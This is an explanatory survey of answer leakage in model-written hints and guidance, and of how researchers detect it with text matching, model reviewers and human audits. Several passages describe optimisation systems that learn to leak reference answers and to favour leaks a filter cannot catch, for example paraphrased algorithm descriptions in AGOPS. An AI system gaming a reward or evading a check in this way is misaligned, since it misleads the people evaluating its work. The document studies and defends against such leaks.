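An automatic search can discover leaks without anyone putting the answer in by mistake. A typical system of this kind repeats four steps:

1. The writer sees a problem and its reference answer, and produces guidance.
2. The solver attempts the problem with that guidance.
3. A program gives a reward of 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
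4. The system adjusts the writer, or its instructions, to make guidance with higher rewards more likely.

The reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the guidance helped. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the solver succeeds 60% of the time with a good hint about method and 98% of the time when told the answer. Stating the answer then earns a higher average reward, so the system moves towards doing that. A hint that leaves the answer out can't earn much more than 0.98, because the highest possible reward is 1. The incentive to state the answer is strongest on hard problems, where a good hint might raise the success rate only to 5%.

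Guidance that happens to contain the answer scores well, so the system produces more like it, even if the writer doesn't intend to leak anything. A penalty for leaks, such as the one Xia and colleagues use, discourages only the leaks that the system detects.

Richter and colleagues built a system of this kind, called AGOPS, to produce advice for people who prompt language models. These people often leave out facts they know but don't realise the model needs. AGOPS searches for a *guideline*, a set of general instructions on what to include for a given type of task. The writer applies the guideline to incomplete questions, using the reference answers as a stand-in for what a user would know. The solver sees only the resulting prompts. GEPA then revises the guideline using the solver's scores and errors.

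When run without a check for leaks, this search found guidelines that made the writer pass on the reference answer. One guideline for coding tasks asked for the "exact key steps/logic" of the reference program, including the starting values of its variables, the limits of its loops and whether it used `<=` or `<`. A solver given that description mostly has to translate it back into code.

To prevent this, Richter and colleagues measure how much of the reference answer the writer has copied. They break the prompt, the answer and the original question into overlapping strings of six characters, and call the resulting sets P, A and Q. The leakage score is

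λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

The score is the share of the answer's strings that appear in the prompt, excluding any already in the question. It ranges from 0, if the writer copied none of these strings, to 1, if the writer copied all of them.

Each dataset has its own threshold, set so that about 99% of complete, properly written questions would pass. The writer produces up to eight prompts for each question, and the system discards any that score above the threshold. If none passes, the solver receives the original incomplete question. A list of phrases such as "The final answer is" catches some prompts that announce an answer without copying much text.

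| Dataset | Threshold | Rejected by leakage score (%) | Rejected by score or phrase list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.30 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.45 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| MediQ (medicine) | 0.40 | 6.7 | 18.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

These figures describe prompts written before any optimisation, when the writer had only its standing instructions not to reveal the answer. The leakage score alone rejected between 3.1% and 10.0% of them. The 10.0% figure comes from a set of 30 questions, so it represents about three prompts.

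On the medical questions, adding the phrase list raised the rejection rate by 11.3 points, more than the score alone rejected. The score detects short answers poorly because it compares the prompt with the whole reference solution. Suppose a worked solution to the bead problem contains 300 different six-character strings. A prompt that includes "is 9/32" reveals the whole answer but copies only two of those strings, so it scores 0.007, far below the lowest threshold.

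Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss paraphrases and "search-space compression", a form of narrowing in which, for example, a prompt gives 9/32 and 1/2 as the only options for the chance of ending with only red beads. They also found that the search still overvalued guidelines that led the writer to leak by accident. A reviewer model or a recovery test might catch more of these leaks, but they considered both too expensive to run throughout the search.

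An imperfect filter also makes the search favour leaks that the filter can't detect, even though GEPA has no information about how the filter works. If the filter rejects all the prompts for a question, the solver works from the incomplete version, and it then gets about 1% of the GSM8K questions right. A leak that passes the filter can raise that to close to 100%.

The final coding guideline suggests that this happened. The search that produced it used the filter, but the guideline still tells the writer to "describe the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". An English description of a program shares few six-character strings with the code, so it can pass the filter while conveying much of the solution. The guideline also fits an exception in the writer's standing instructions, which allow the writer to draw on the reference answer if the request is explicit about what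 to take from it.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the solver, accuracy on the incomplete GSM8K questions rose from 8.9% without a guideline to 90.6% with one. Much of this gain must be legitimate, because the questions could not be answered without the missing facts, and the guideline writer could recover those facts from the reference solutions.

The coding result is harder to interpret. The solver scored 87.6% with the guideline and 77.0% with the benchmark's full task descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in the descriptions. One task asks for a function that checks whether text represents an integer. For empty text, the reference program returns `None`, a value meaning "nothing", and the benchmark marks any other result as wrong. A solver could not infer this from the description. A prompt that mentions it fills a gap in the description but also reveals a detail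 of the reference program.

All these scores come from a writer that could see the reference answers to the test questions. Richter and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound on what people could achieve, and didn't test the guidelines with real users. The gains therefore show how much useful information a writer can take from an answer without triggering the filter, not how much the advice would help someone who doesn't have the answer.

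The best evidence against widespread leakage is a test in which Richter and colleagues asked a model to reconstruct the reference answers from the writer's prompts. On the mathematics and medical questions, the reconstructions were about as close to the reference answers as ones made from the complete original questions, but on the coding tasks they were closer. This makes wholesale copying unlikely outside coding. However, the test measured how closely the wording matched across the whole worked solution, so a prompt that leaked only the final number would hardly have affected the result.

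## Text matching and model reviewers

The easiest way to look for leaks is to search the guidance for the answer. A program can search tens of thousands of hints in seconds, and anyone who repeats the search gets the same result. But it finds only the text it searches for, and some matches are harmless.

### Searching for the answer

Searching a hint for the answer can cause false alarms when the answer is short. Suppose the problem is "4 friends share 16 apples equally. How many does each get?" The hint "Divide the apples among the 4 friends" contains the answer but only repeats the question. The search could ignore anything already in the question, as Richter and colleagues' leakage score does, but then it would miss the leak in "Each friend gets 4". Answers such as "yes" or "A" cause the same problem.

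Exact matching misses answers written in a different form. A search for "9/32" in hints for the bead problem would not find "18/64", "0.28125" or "nine thirty-seconds". *Normalised matching* reduces these misses by putting both texts into a standard form before comparing them, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, turning plurals into singulars and converting fractions to decimals. A program that can also do arithmetic will match "4/32 + 3/32 + 2/32". *SciIF* (2026), a test of whether models follow scientific instructions, uses rules like these to read formulas and compare numbers within a tolerance.

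Normalisation can't match "the chance that a green bead is left is 23/32" to the answer 9/32, because the two numbers are related only through the problem. The rules can also make a program miss an answer that is stated outright. If it ignores any number followed by a full stop, to avoid finding 4 in "4.5", it will miss "The answer is 4."

*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* shows the uses and limits of text matching. The researchers gave a tutor model a school mathematics problem, a weaker model's wrong solution and the correct answer, and it wrote a hint without revealing the answer. They used 250 problems in each of 11 languages and searched the hints for the answer as a stand-alone number.

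The highest leak rate was 8.3% for the smaller tutor, Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2% for the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates came from hints in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, with the tutor's instructions in the same language. When the instructions were in English, the larger tutor had the higher rate in every comparison, for example 1.9% against 0.7%. The larger tutor may have revealed more answers or put more numbers of every kind into its hints. The search can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers warn that it produces some false alarms.

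These percentages are shares of all the problems, including those the weaker model solved on its first attempt, for which the tutor wrote no hint. The share of hints that contained the answer must therefore be higher. If the weaker model had solved half the problems unaided, a reported 8.3% would mean that 16.6% of the hints contained the answer.

The researchers also checked the hints that turned a wrong answer into a right one. If direct leaks explained the improvement, many of these hints would contain the answer. In most languages almost none did, though the share exceeded 2% in Thai and Swahili. This is good evidence that the tutors didn't raise scores simply by stating the answer, but it doesn't rule out hints that revealed the answer without stating it.

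### Graded scores

*HintEval* scores each hint's leakage from 0 to 1 instead of giving a yes or no. One of its examples asks which musician's album "Bad" produced five consecutive number-one singles (Michael Jackson). The table compares the leakage scores of three hints with their convergence, which measures how far a hint narrows down the possible answers.

| Hint | Convergence | Leakage score |
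|---|---|---|
| "He is called the 'King of Pop'." | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| "His famous move is 'moon walk'." | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| "This musician has 39 Guinness World records." | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The hint about records gets the highest leakage score although it narrows the answer down the least. Most people who know pop music would find "King of Pop" far more revealing. A score like this may partly reflect how closely the hint's words relate to the answer, which isn't the same as how easily a solver could work it out.

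In two large collections of hints, convergence and leakage tended to rise together, so removing hints with high leakage scores is likely to remove some of the most informative ones too.

Using a graded score as a filter requires choosing a cut-off. *HintEval* generated 2,500 hints for 500 factual questions and removed the 11% that scored above 0.8. Twenty people then rated the remaining 2,214 hints for leakage on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the average rating was 1.76.

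The automatic scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with these ratings, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means neither tends to rise with the other. The scores therefore rank hints in roughly the order people would, with many exceptions. People rated only the hints that survived the filter, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 286 deleted hints should have been deleted or whether 0.8 was a sensible cut-off.

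In another experiment with the toolkit, four models wrote hints for the same questions with and without seeing the answers. The hints generally had lower leakage scores when the models had seen the answers, possibly because a model that had seen the answer could avoid naming it, while one that hadn't may have named it by accident. At least by this measure, hiding the answer from the model isn't a reliable way to prevent leaks.

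### A reviewer model compared with learners

A reviewer model can recognise an answer in unanticipated wording. *Reasoning that Travels* uses one for multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles because the answer may appear as an option, a paraphrase or a grid. The researchers checked 50 of the model's decisions by hand for each dataset.

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* compares a reviewer model with text matching and with people. Eighteen models each wrote four hints for each of 1,000 science questions. A program searched the hints for the exact answer. The reviewer model, Gemma3-27B, used the question, the answer and the hints to classify, yes or no, whether the hints leaked the answer.

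| Writer | Exact answer found (%) | Flagged by the reviewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 5.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.4 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.1 | 47.9 |

Gemma3-27B leaked least of the 18 models by exact matching, but according to the reviewer, Gemma3-1B did. Gemma3-27B also reviewed its own hints and flagged almost half of them, so there is no obvious sign that it was biased towards its own hints.

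The researchers then gave hints from Mistral-Small-24B to 41 people taking a science quiz. After each question, the participants saw the correct answer and reported whether each hint had given it away. They said yes for 15% of hints written in advance and 18% of hints adapted to their wrong answers.

The researchers measured how well each automatic check matched these reports. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of leaks that the check flags.

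| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 83.4% | 7.5% |
| Reviewer model | 26.6% | 18.3% |

For every 1,000 leaks that participants reported, exact matching would find 75 and raise about 15 false alarms. The reviewer would find 183 and raise about 505 false alarms, a precision of about 27%. Flagging hints at random would have a precision of about 16%, so the reviewer did only modestly better than chance.

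Exact matching missed some leaks because it didn't match "capillary" with "capillaries" or "volcano" with "volcanic", which normalisation could have fixed. Spotting others required knowledge. One question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and participants said that "It is the first element on the periodic table" gave away hydrogen.

The reviewer's false alarms are harder to interpret. On the question of which metal is most abundant in the Earth's crust, it flagged a pair of hints that mentioned bauxite. Bauxite is an ore of aluminium, so the hints reveal the answer to anyone who knows that, but the participant who saw them didn't report a leak. The reviewer may have flagged an inference that an expert could make but this participant could not.

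The participants' reports aren't a perfect standard either, because participants already knew the answer when they judged the hints, which can make a vague clue seem obvious. The results show that this reviewer, given only a loose instruction about what to flag, was a poor guide to what participants considered a leak. A reviewer with a stricter definition could do better or worse.

### How a reviewer reaches a decision

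A reviewer's decision depends first on what it is given. The reviewer in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* is not given the problem, so it cannot detect that "23/32" reveals the answer to the bead problem. Providing the reference solution along with the problem helps further, because the solution shows which conclusions the solver was supposed to reach unaided.

When applying a definition of leakage, a capable reviewer might use a good hint about method to solve the problem and then wrongly report that the hint contained the answer. Some instructions therefore limit what the reviewer may work out. *SciIF* similarly forbids its reviewers, which check scientific answers rather than hints, from filling in missing steps themselves. If such a rule is too strict, the reviewer will miss answer-equivalent leaks, since recognising one usually takes a little reasoning.

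Some reviewers must also give evidence. The reviewer used by Tian and colleagues must quote one or two short passages word for word from the hint whenever it reports a violation. It may not quote the reference solution, which contains the answer and could make a harmless hint look like a leak. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the hint, and a person can check the flag without rereading everything. But a reviewer that finds no violation has nothing to quote, so the requirement does little to prevent missed leaks.

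The simplest way to deal with flagged hints is to drop them. Hou and colleagues dropped the 2.6% of hints that still failed an automatic editor's checks, though those checks covered more than leakage. Dropping hints can skew a dataset if hints for some kinds of problem leak answers more often than others. For example, short hints for yes-or-no questions might be dropped more often than hints for long calculations.

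Another option is to ask the writer for new hints until one passes review. This works well if the writer rarely leaks, but poorly on problems where it usually does. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of leaks and passes 98% of clean hints. If half of the writer's hints for a problem leak, about 9% of the hints that pass will be leaks. If nine in ten leak, about 48% will be.

A third option is to edit the hint, using the quoted evidence to find the words to change. But deleting a direct leak can leave an answer-equivalent one behind, so an edited hint needs another review.

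### An audit of hints for 29,434 problems

Tian and colleagues checked the guidance for their self-distillation experiments with both text matching and a reviewer model. Their training set has 29,434 mathematics problems with reference solutions. For each problem, a writer model produced hints at three levels of detail. From most to least specific, these were the named *strategy* and more abstract *framing* described earlier, and a *category*, such as "Elementary algebra: ordering of exponential terms with different bases and exponents."

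They repeated this with a second, much smaller writer. The larger writer was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the smaller one was Qwen3-8B.

A program first searched both writers' hints for all 29,434 problems and found no match with any answer. Short numbers were unlikely to cause false matches because the writers were instructed to leave out the problem's numbers.

For the second stage, Tian and colleagues sampled 1,200 problems, keeping the full set's mix of answer types (numerical answers, expressions or text, multiple-choice answers and proofs) and of short and long solutions. They used the same problems for both writers, giving 3,600 hints from each.

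A reviewer model examined the three hints for each problem together and labelled each hint a direct leak, an answer-equivalent leak, clean or uncertain. It also checked that each hint stayed at its intended level. For example, a strategy hint couldn't include worked-out calculations, and a category hint couldn't suggest a method.

The reviewer did this twice, with different instructions. In one pass, its instructions were to be conservative, apply the definitions literally and infer nothing that the hint didn't state. In the other, they were to search for subtle leaks without penalising a hint for being useful. When the results differed, the case could go to an *adjudicator*, which made its decision without seeing the earlier ones. The adjudicator handled 31 problems for the larger writer and 67 for the smaller one.

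The audit found answer-equivalent leaks at every level but no direct leaks. In the table, *agreement* is the share of hints on which the two sets of instructions led to the same decision about leakage.

| | Larger writer: leaks | Agreement | κ | Smaller writer: leaks | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 17 of 1,200 (1.42%) | 97.83% | 0.527 | 50 of 1,200 (4.17%) | 96.75% | 0.695 |
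| Framing | 4 of 1,200 (0.33%) | 99.58% | 0.614 | 31 of 1,200 (2.58%) | 98.17% | 0.694 |
| Category | 1 of 1,200 (0.08%) | 99.83% | 0.000 | 2 of 1,200 (0.17%) | 100.00% | 1.000 |

More detailed hints leaked more often, and the smaller writer leaked more than the larger one at every level of detail. Even a category can leak the answer, as when a problem asks how many integer solutions an equation has and the category is "equations with no integer solutions".

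If the sample is representative, about 420 of the larger writer's 29,434 strategies contain an answer-equivalent leak, and the text search found none of them. The smaller writer's total would be about 1,230. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these leaks may have affected some of their training results.

#### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement of 98% or 99% sounds impressive, but two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time whether or not they can recognise a leak. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

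κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged hints at random at its actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For the larger writer's categories, one set of instructions led to no flags and the other to two, so the verdicts agreed on 1,198 of 1,200 hints (99.83%). But a reviewer that flags nothing agrees with any other reviewer on every hint the other passes, so the agreement expected by chance is also 1,198 of 1,200. Kappa is zero because its numerator is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance.

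This zero is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews. If the first reviewer had also flagged one of those two hints, kappa would have been 0.67. With so few leaks, a single decision can change kappa that much, and the perfect score for the smaller writer's categories rests on only two flagged hints.

The result for strategies is more informative. For the larger writer, the two reviews disagreed on 26 hints, more than the 17 finally classified as leaks. The agreement and kappa figures imply that both reviews flagged about 15 hints, so the adjudicator seems to have rejected most of the disputed flags. The final rate depends heavily on the adjudicator's judgement, since accepting every disputed flag would have raised the rate from 1.4% to 3.4%.

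#### One model in every role

The same model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, carried out both reviews and the adjudication. Kappa therefore measures how consistent its decisions are under different instructions, not whether they are correct. If the model fails to detect that a statement determines the answer, it may miss the leak in both reviews, and the case won't reach the adjudicator. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompts doesn't make the judgements independent.

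Two reviewers that each miss 30% of leaks would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same leaks. Asking one model twice would probably give a miss rate somewhere in between.

The larger of the two models that wrote the hints also reviewed them. When reviewing its own hints, it may have missed the same implications it missed when writing them, which would make its measured leak rate too low. This could explain part of the gap between its rate of 1.42% and the smaller model's 4.17%, though a much smaller model may well follow instructions less reliably.

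*SciIF* uses models from two companies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and an answer meets a requirement only if both models judge that it does. The two applied different standards to the same answer, so the researchers studied their disagreements on a separate set of examples and wrote the resulting rules into a shared prompt. Models from different companies can still share blind spots, but they are less likely to make exactly the same mistakes.

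### Rules that fit a single case

A rule that fits only one case can carry that case's answer without looking like a leak.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which research proposals people will prefer, using only what was known when the proposals were written. During training, a teacher model also sees what happened later, including results and citations, and uses this information to revise the written scoring rules and lessons that the predicting model will follow. Fan, Wang and colleagues therefore had to guard against answer leakage.

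A lesson such as "Proposals about quantum Hamiltonian descent deserve 2 out of 3 for novelty" would just record one proposal's score if no other proposal fit the description, even though it is worded as a rule. By contrast, one lesson that the system accepted reserves the highest novelty score for a basic technique or formal object that earlier work lacks. Anyone can apply that lesson to any proposal without knowing what happened later.

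An automatic screen rejects revisions that contain later outcomes, reference answers or conditions that nobody could have checked when the proposal was written. The instructions also ban rules about a particular pair of proposals. The screen looks for known patterns, so a paraphrase might get through. A revision that passes must then help on proposals that the teacher didn't use to write it. This second test should catch a rule that only stores one proposal's score, because such a rule won't help with any other proposal.

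Fan and colleagues apply a stricter test when learning an individual researcher's preferences from 15 comparisons between proposals. A new rule must apply to at least five of the 15 and correct at least one wrong prediction without making any correct one wrong. For each comparison, the system estimates the rule's weight from the other 14, so a rule isn't credited merely for fitting the comparison that tests it.

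This last test is meant to avoid rules that fit by accident, but a similar test would catch many principles that carry one problem's answer. In the study, removing the test only slightly reduced confidence-weighted accuracy on new comparisons after all 15 examples, from 0.613 to 0.602.

This kind of test can't replace a leak check, because it would reject nearly every hint written for a single problem, even harmless ones, and it would accept the general formula for the bead problem, which leaks the answer.

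### When leaks are rare

When leaks are rare, even an accurate reviewer's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 hints leak, and the reviewer flags 90% of the leaks (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and passes 98% of the clean hints (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean hints | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

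Suppose a model reviewer checks 10,000 hints, 100 of which leak the answer. It flags 90 of the leaks, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the clean hints, which adds 198 false flags. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore only 31%. If 20% of the hints leaked, the same reviewer would raise 1,800 correct flags and 160 false ones, and its precision would be 92%. A reviewer's precision on one set of guidance therefore may not carry over to another set where leaks are more or less common.

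This reviewer would still be a good filter. Dropping every hint it flags would cut the share of hints that leak the answer from 1% to 0.1% and lose only 2% of the clean hints. But the share it flags, 2.88%, would be a misleading estimate of the leak rate because it is nearly three times the true rate.

Researchers who know the reviewer's error rates can correct the estimate:

true leak rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

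The corrected leak rate here is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%. When leaks are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the researchers estimated the specificity at 97% instead of 98%, the formula would give a negative leak rate. They would need to check many clean hints by hand to measure specificity precisely enough.

The same problem affects the audit by Tian and colleagues. A reviewer with a specificity of 98.6% would flag about 17 of 1,200 hints even if none leaked, as many as the audit found among the larger writer's strategies. The adjudicator and the quoted evidence make it unlikely that all 17 are false alarms, but Tian and colleagues did not measure the reviewer's error rates. Someone could check the larger writer's 22 flagged hints in an afternoon, but finding missed leaks would mean reading many of the other 3,578.

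A second reviewer can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the researchers combine the two decisions. The next table assumes that both reviewers have the accuracy given above and make mistakes independently.

| Flag a hint if… | Leaks caught, of 100 | Clean hints flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer flags it | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| either reviewer flags it | 99 | 392 | 20% |
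| both reviewers flag it | 81 | 4 | 95% |

Flagging a hint if either reviewer objects suits researchers who want clean training data and can accept losing some good hints. Requiring both to object gives a more trustworthy list of leaks but misses nearly a fifth of all leaks. Both improvements depend on the reviewers making independent errors. If the second reviewer is the same model and repeats the same mistakes, every row of the table will match the first.

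## Human audit and manual revision

People can spot leaks that a reviewer model misses, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have them check samples rather than everything. People also decide what counts as a leak, settle disputed flags and rewrite hints that leak.

### Setting the definition and settling flags

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) uses human judgements to calibrate a model that reviews possible leaks. A program flags any message containing the digits of the answer, and the model decides whether the message really leaks it. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions until its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for student messages and 0.81 for tutor messages, each measured on only 30 examples. If the researchers also used those examples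 to refine the instructions, agreement on new messages would probably be lower.

People can also identify false alarms in the results of a text search. Van Adrichem and colleagues took correct solutions to problems from the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, and had a model rewrite them to stop just before the answer. They searched the rewritten solutions for the answer and inspected the matches.

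| | Solutions | Contained the answer string | Stated the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 600 | 19 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1,760 | 158 | 2 |

Deleting every match would have removed 171 other solutions along with the six that stated the answer. Most of the 171 were probably harmless, since the string could be a quantity from the problem or part of a longer number. But in some solutions the string was the value just before the final step, which a solver could copy. The inspection covered only the matches, so it would have missed any leaks in the other 2,183 solutions.

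### An audit of rewritten problems

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combined automatic checks with a human audit. It tested whether models solve more problems after another model has restated them. The rewriting model saw only the problem, not the answer, but it could still leak anything it worked out itself.

A rewrite was *legal* if it preserved the problem's meaning, constraints, goal, correct answers and answer format, and didn't leak the answer. It also couldn't include intermediate results that a solver would have to work out. The study used three families of rewrites:

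- *Decomposition* lists the subgoals without solving them.
- *Typed reformulation* presents the problem as a different kind of task, for example by turning an instruction to change a list into a question about what the list should contain afterwards.
- *Concept reduction* removes story details and, in its most abstract form, turns the problem into symbols.

The checks had four stages:

1. A program looked for missing numbers, changed units, inserted answers and similar faults.
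2. GPT-4o, which was not one of the solvers, compared each rewrite with the original and flagged leaks or changes to the task.
3. If a rewrite failed, a model generated another, up to a fixed number of retries that Zhang and colleagues don't specify.
4. People checked a sample covering all the benchmarks and families, with one annotator per rewrite.

To measure how consistent human judgements were, two annotators independently labelled 240 validated rewrites as legal or illegal.

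| Family | Rewrites | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 80 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Typed reformulation | 80 | 93.8% | 0.82 |
| Concept reduction | 80 | 91.2% | 0.34 |
| All | 240 | 95.0% | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low kappa for concept reduction to the rarity of illegal rewrites, which makes chance agreement more likely. Rarity is only part of the explanation, since illegal rewrites were at least as rare in decomposition, where kappa was 1.

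The published figures for concept reduction are precise enough to reconstruct the labels. Agreement of 91.2% means that the annotators disagreed on seven of the 80 rewrites. If most rewrites were legal, a kappa of 0.34 is possible only if one annotator labelled nine rewrites illegal and the other labelled just two of those nine illegal. The first annotator therefore judged 11% of the rewrites illegal, and the second judged 2.5% illegal. Of the 73 rewrites they agreed on, 71 were ones that both considered legal.

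Concept reduction may be harder to judge because simplifying a problem can involve solving part of it. For example, a rewrite of the bead problem might ask for the probability that exactly two of the three draws are green. One annotator could accept this as a restatement, while another could object that the solver was supposed to work out how many draws must be green. A more precise rule would help more than extra annotators.

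The same calculation for all 240 rewrites implies that 18 were labelled illegal by both annotators and 30 by at least one. Between 7.5% and 12.5% of the rewrites were therefore faulty despite passing the earlier checks. These figures include every kind of fault, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many were leaks.

### An audit of feedback written with hindsight

Guidance can also leak information about later events. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to review research papers and suggest specific improvements. To create the training data, they gave GPT-5.4 a reviewer's criticism and the authors' rebuttal, and had it expand the criticism into detailed feedback. The rebuttal often describes a good way to fix the problem, but the feedback must not mention the rebuttal because the original reviewer could not have seen it.

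Automatic filters check each piece of feedback for references to the rebuttal or the revised paper, descriptions of what the authors have already done, text copied from the rebuttal, and vague suggestions. If the feedback fails, the system regenerates it once and discards it if it fails again.

Two annotators then checked 500 pieces of feedback, sampled across conferences, years and types of criticism. They scored each on four criteria, and a third person settled disagreements about whether a piece was acceptable overall.

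| Criterion | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps the reviewer's original concern | 93.2% |
| Suggests a revision that the rebuttal supports | 86.4% |
| Identifies a plausible place to make the revision | 88.0% |
| Doesn't leak the rebuttal | 97.6% |
| Acceptable overall | 84.8% |

Twelve of the 500 pieces leaked the rebuttal. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%, or roughly 400 to 1,600 leaks in a dataset of 40,000. Checking for other faults was also worthwhile, because an audit for leaks alone would have missed at least 64 of the 76 unacceptable pieces.

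The 97.6% pass rate depends on a narrow definition of leakage. Feedback passes if it reads like an initial review and doesn't mention the rebuttal or later changes, even if it recommends the exact experiment that the authors went on to run. The second criterion requires the rebuttal to support the suggestion. This makes sense because Ma and colleagues want the model to learn from the authors' solutions, but the audit can't show whether a reviewer without hindsight could have made the same suggestions. Ma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for overall acceptability but none for leakage alone.

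### How many hints to check

If a share p of the hints leak, the chance that a random sample of n contains no leaks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Hou and colleagues checked 100 hints by hand and found no leaks. Their result is compatible with a true leak rate near 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time. Tian and colleagues studied three kinds of hint from their larger writer and found leaks in 17 of 1,200 strategies, the most detailed kind, or 1.42%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about 24% of the time.

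As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n hints contains no leaks, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean hints, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. This assumes the person checking recognises every leak. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit from 100 apparently clean hints rises from about 3% to 4.2%.

Sampling flagged and unflagged hints separately gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of reading. In the earlier example of 10,000 hints, the reviewer model flagged 288, including 90 of the 100 leaks. Suppose the researchers don't know how many leaks there are and have time to read 600 hints.

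A random sample of 600 hints would contain about six leaks, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the researchers instead read all 288 flagged hints and a random 312 of the 9,712 unflagged ones, the standard error would fall to just under 0.2 points. A simple random sample would need about 2,500 hints to match this.

They can't just divide the leaks they find by 600, because flagged hints make up nearly half of the sample but only 2.9% of the full set. Instead, they should weight each group by its true size:

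leak rate = (share flagged × leak rate among flagged hints) + (share unflagged × leak rate among unflagged hints)

The sample of unflagged hints would most likely contain no leaks. By the rule of thumb, fewer than about 93 of the unflagged hints (1%) would then leak. Adding the 90 leaks among the flagged hints gives a total between 90 and about 183.

The audit by Tian and colleagues could be extended in the same way. Their reviewer found leaks in 22 of the larger writer's 3,600 hints across all three kinds. This rate of 0.6% is lower than the rate for strategies alone because the more abstract hints leaked less often. If someone read 300 of the remaining 3,578 hints and found no leaks, the audit would probably have missed fewer than 36 leaking hints.

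### Revising a leaking hint

Suppose a hint for the bead problem reads: "Both green beads must come out. This can happen in three orders, with chances 4/32, 3/32 and 2/32. Add them." Under the definition in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, this hint doesn't need revising, because it never states the total. Under a definition that includes answer-equivalent leaks, someone could revise it as follows:

1. **Find the leak.** Here, it is the three fractions.
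2. **Remove the computed values and keep the method.** The new hint could be "Both green beads must come out. Find the chance of each order in which this can happen, then add the chances."
3. **Check the whole hint for leaks again.** An editor who replaced the fractions with "three chances, each a multiple of 1/32" would still have narrowed down the answer.
4. **Check that the hint is still useful.** "Consider every case" doesn't leak anything, but it probably doesn't help much either. The solver should do better with the revised hint than with no hint.

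If the solver is supposed to discover that both green beads must come out, the revised hint still reveals a decisive step. The editor could shorten it to "Track the number of green beads" and repeat both checks.

After removing the answer, an editor still has to decide how much help to leave in. Canedo and Chethan gave the agent an error message saying that coconut milk isn't traditional in French cuisine. They could instead have given it only an error code, or told it that the recipe needed a traditional French dairy substitute. None of these versions names the replacement ingredient, but they help an agent to different degrees.

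A reviewer can check for leaks and usefulness together. *SPRING-5* (2026) tests whether AI agents use software tools better after someone corrects misleading documentation. Two engineers went through all 20 task groups with the dataset's author, checking that each corrected text stated the missing rule without giving away the task. Working with the author makes it easier to resolve misunderstandings, but it also made the engineers' judgements less independent.

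Human revisions also need checking because they can introduce new leaks. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints to help classmates fix code, then revised them after seeing a hint from a GPT model. Some of the revised hints revealed the full solution.

### Revising, regenerating or deleting

Revising a hint keeps both the problem and the useful parts of the hint, but it takes the most human work. Revision makes the most sense when the leak is limited to a few words or the problem is hard to replace.

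Regenerating a hint takes less work than revising it by hand and also keeps the problem in the dataset, but each new attempt is another chance for a leak to go undetected. A retry limit reduces this risk but leaves some problems without an acceptable hint.

Deleting a whole problem reliably removes a known leak, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose a solver scores 40% on a benchmark's 800 calculation problems and 70% on its 200 yes-or-no questions, for an overall score of 46%. If hints for yes-or-no questions leak more often, the researchers might delete half of those questions but only 5% of the calculation problems. The solver's score would then fall to 43.5%, even though its ability hadn't changed.

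After deleting problems whose hints leak the answer, researchers should compare scores with and without hints on the same remaining problems to measure the guided gain fairly. The result applies only to those problems, so they should also report how many of each type they deleted. Deleting only the hint and keeping the problem preserves the mix of problems but lowers the average gain, because some problems no longer have a hint.

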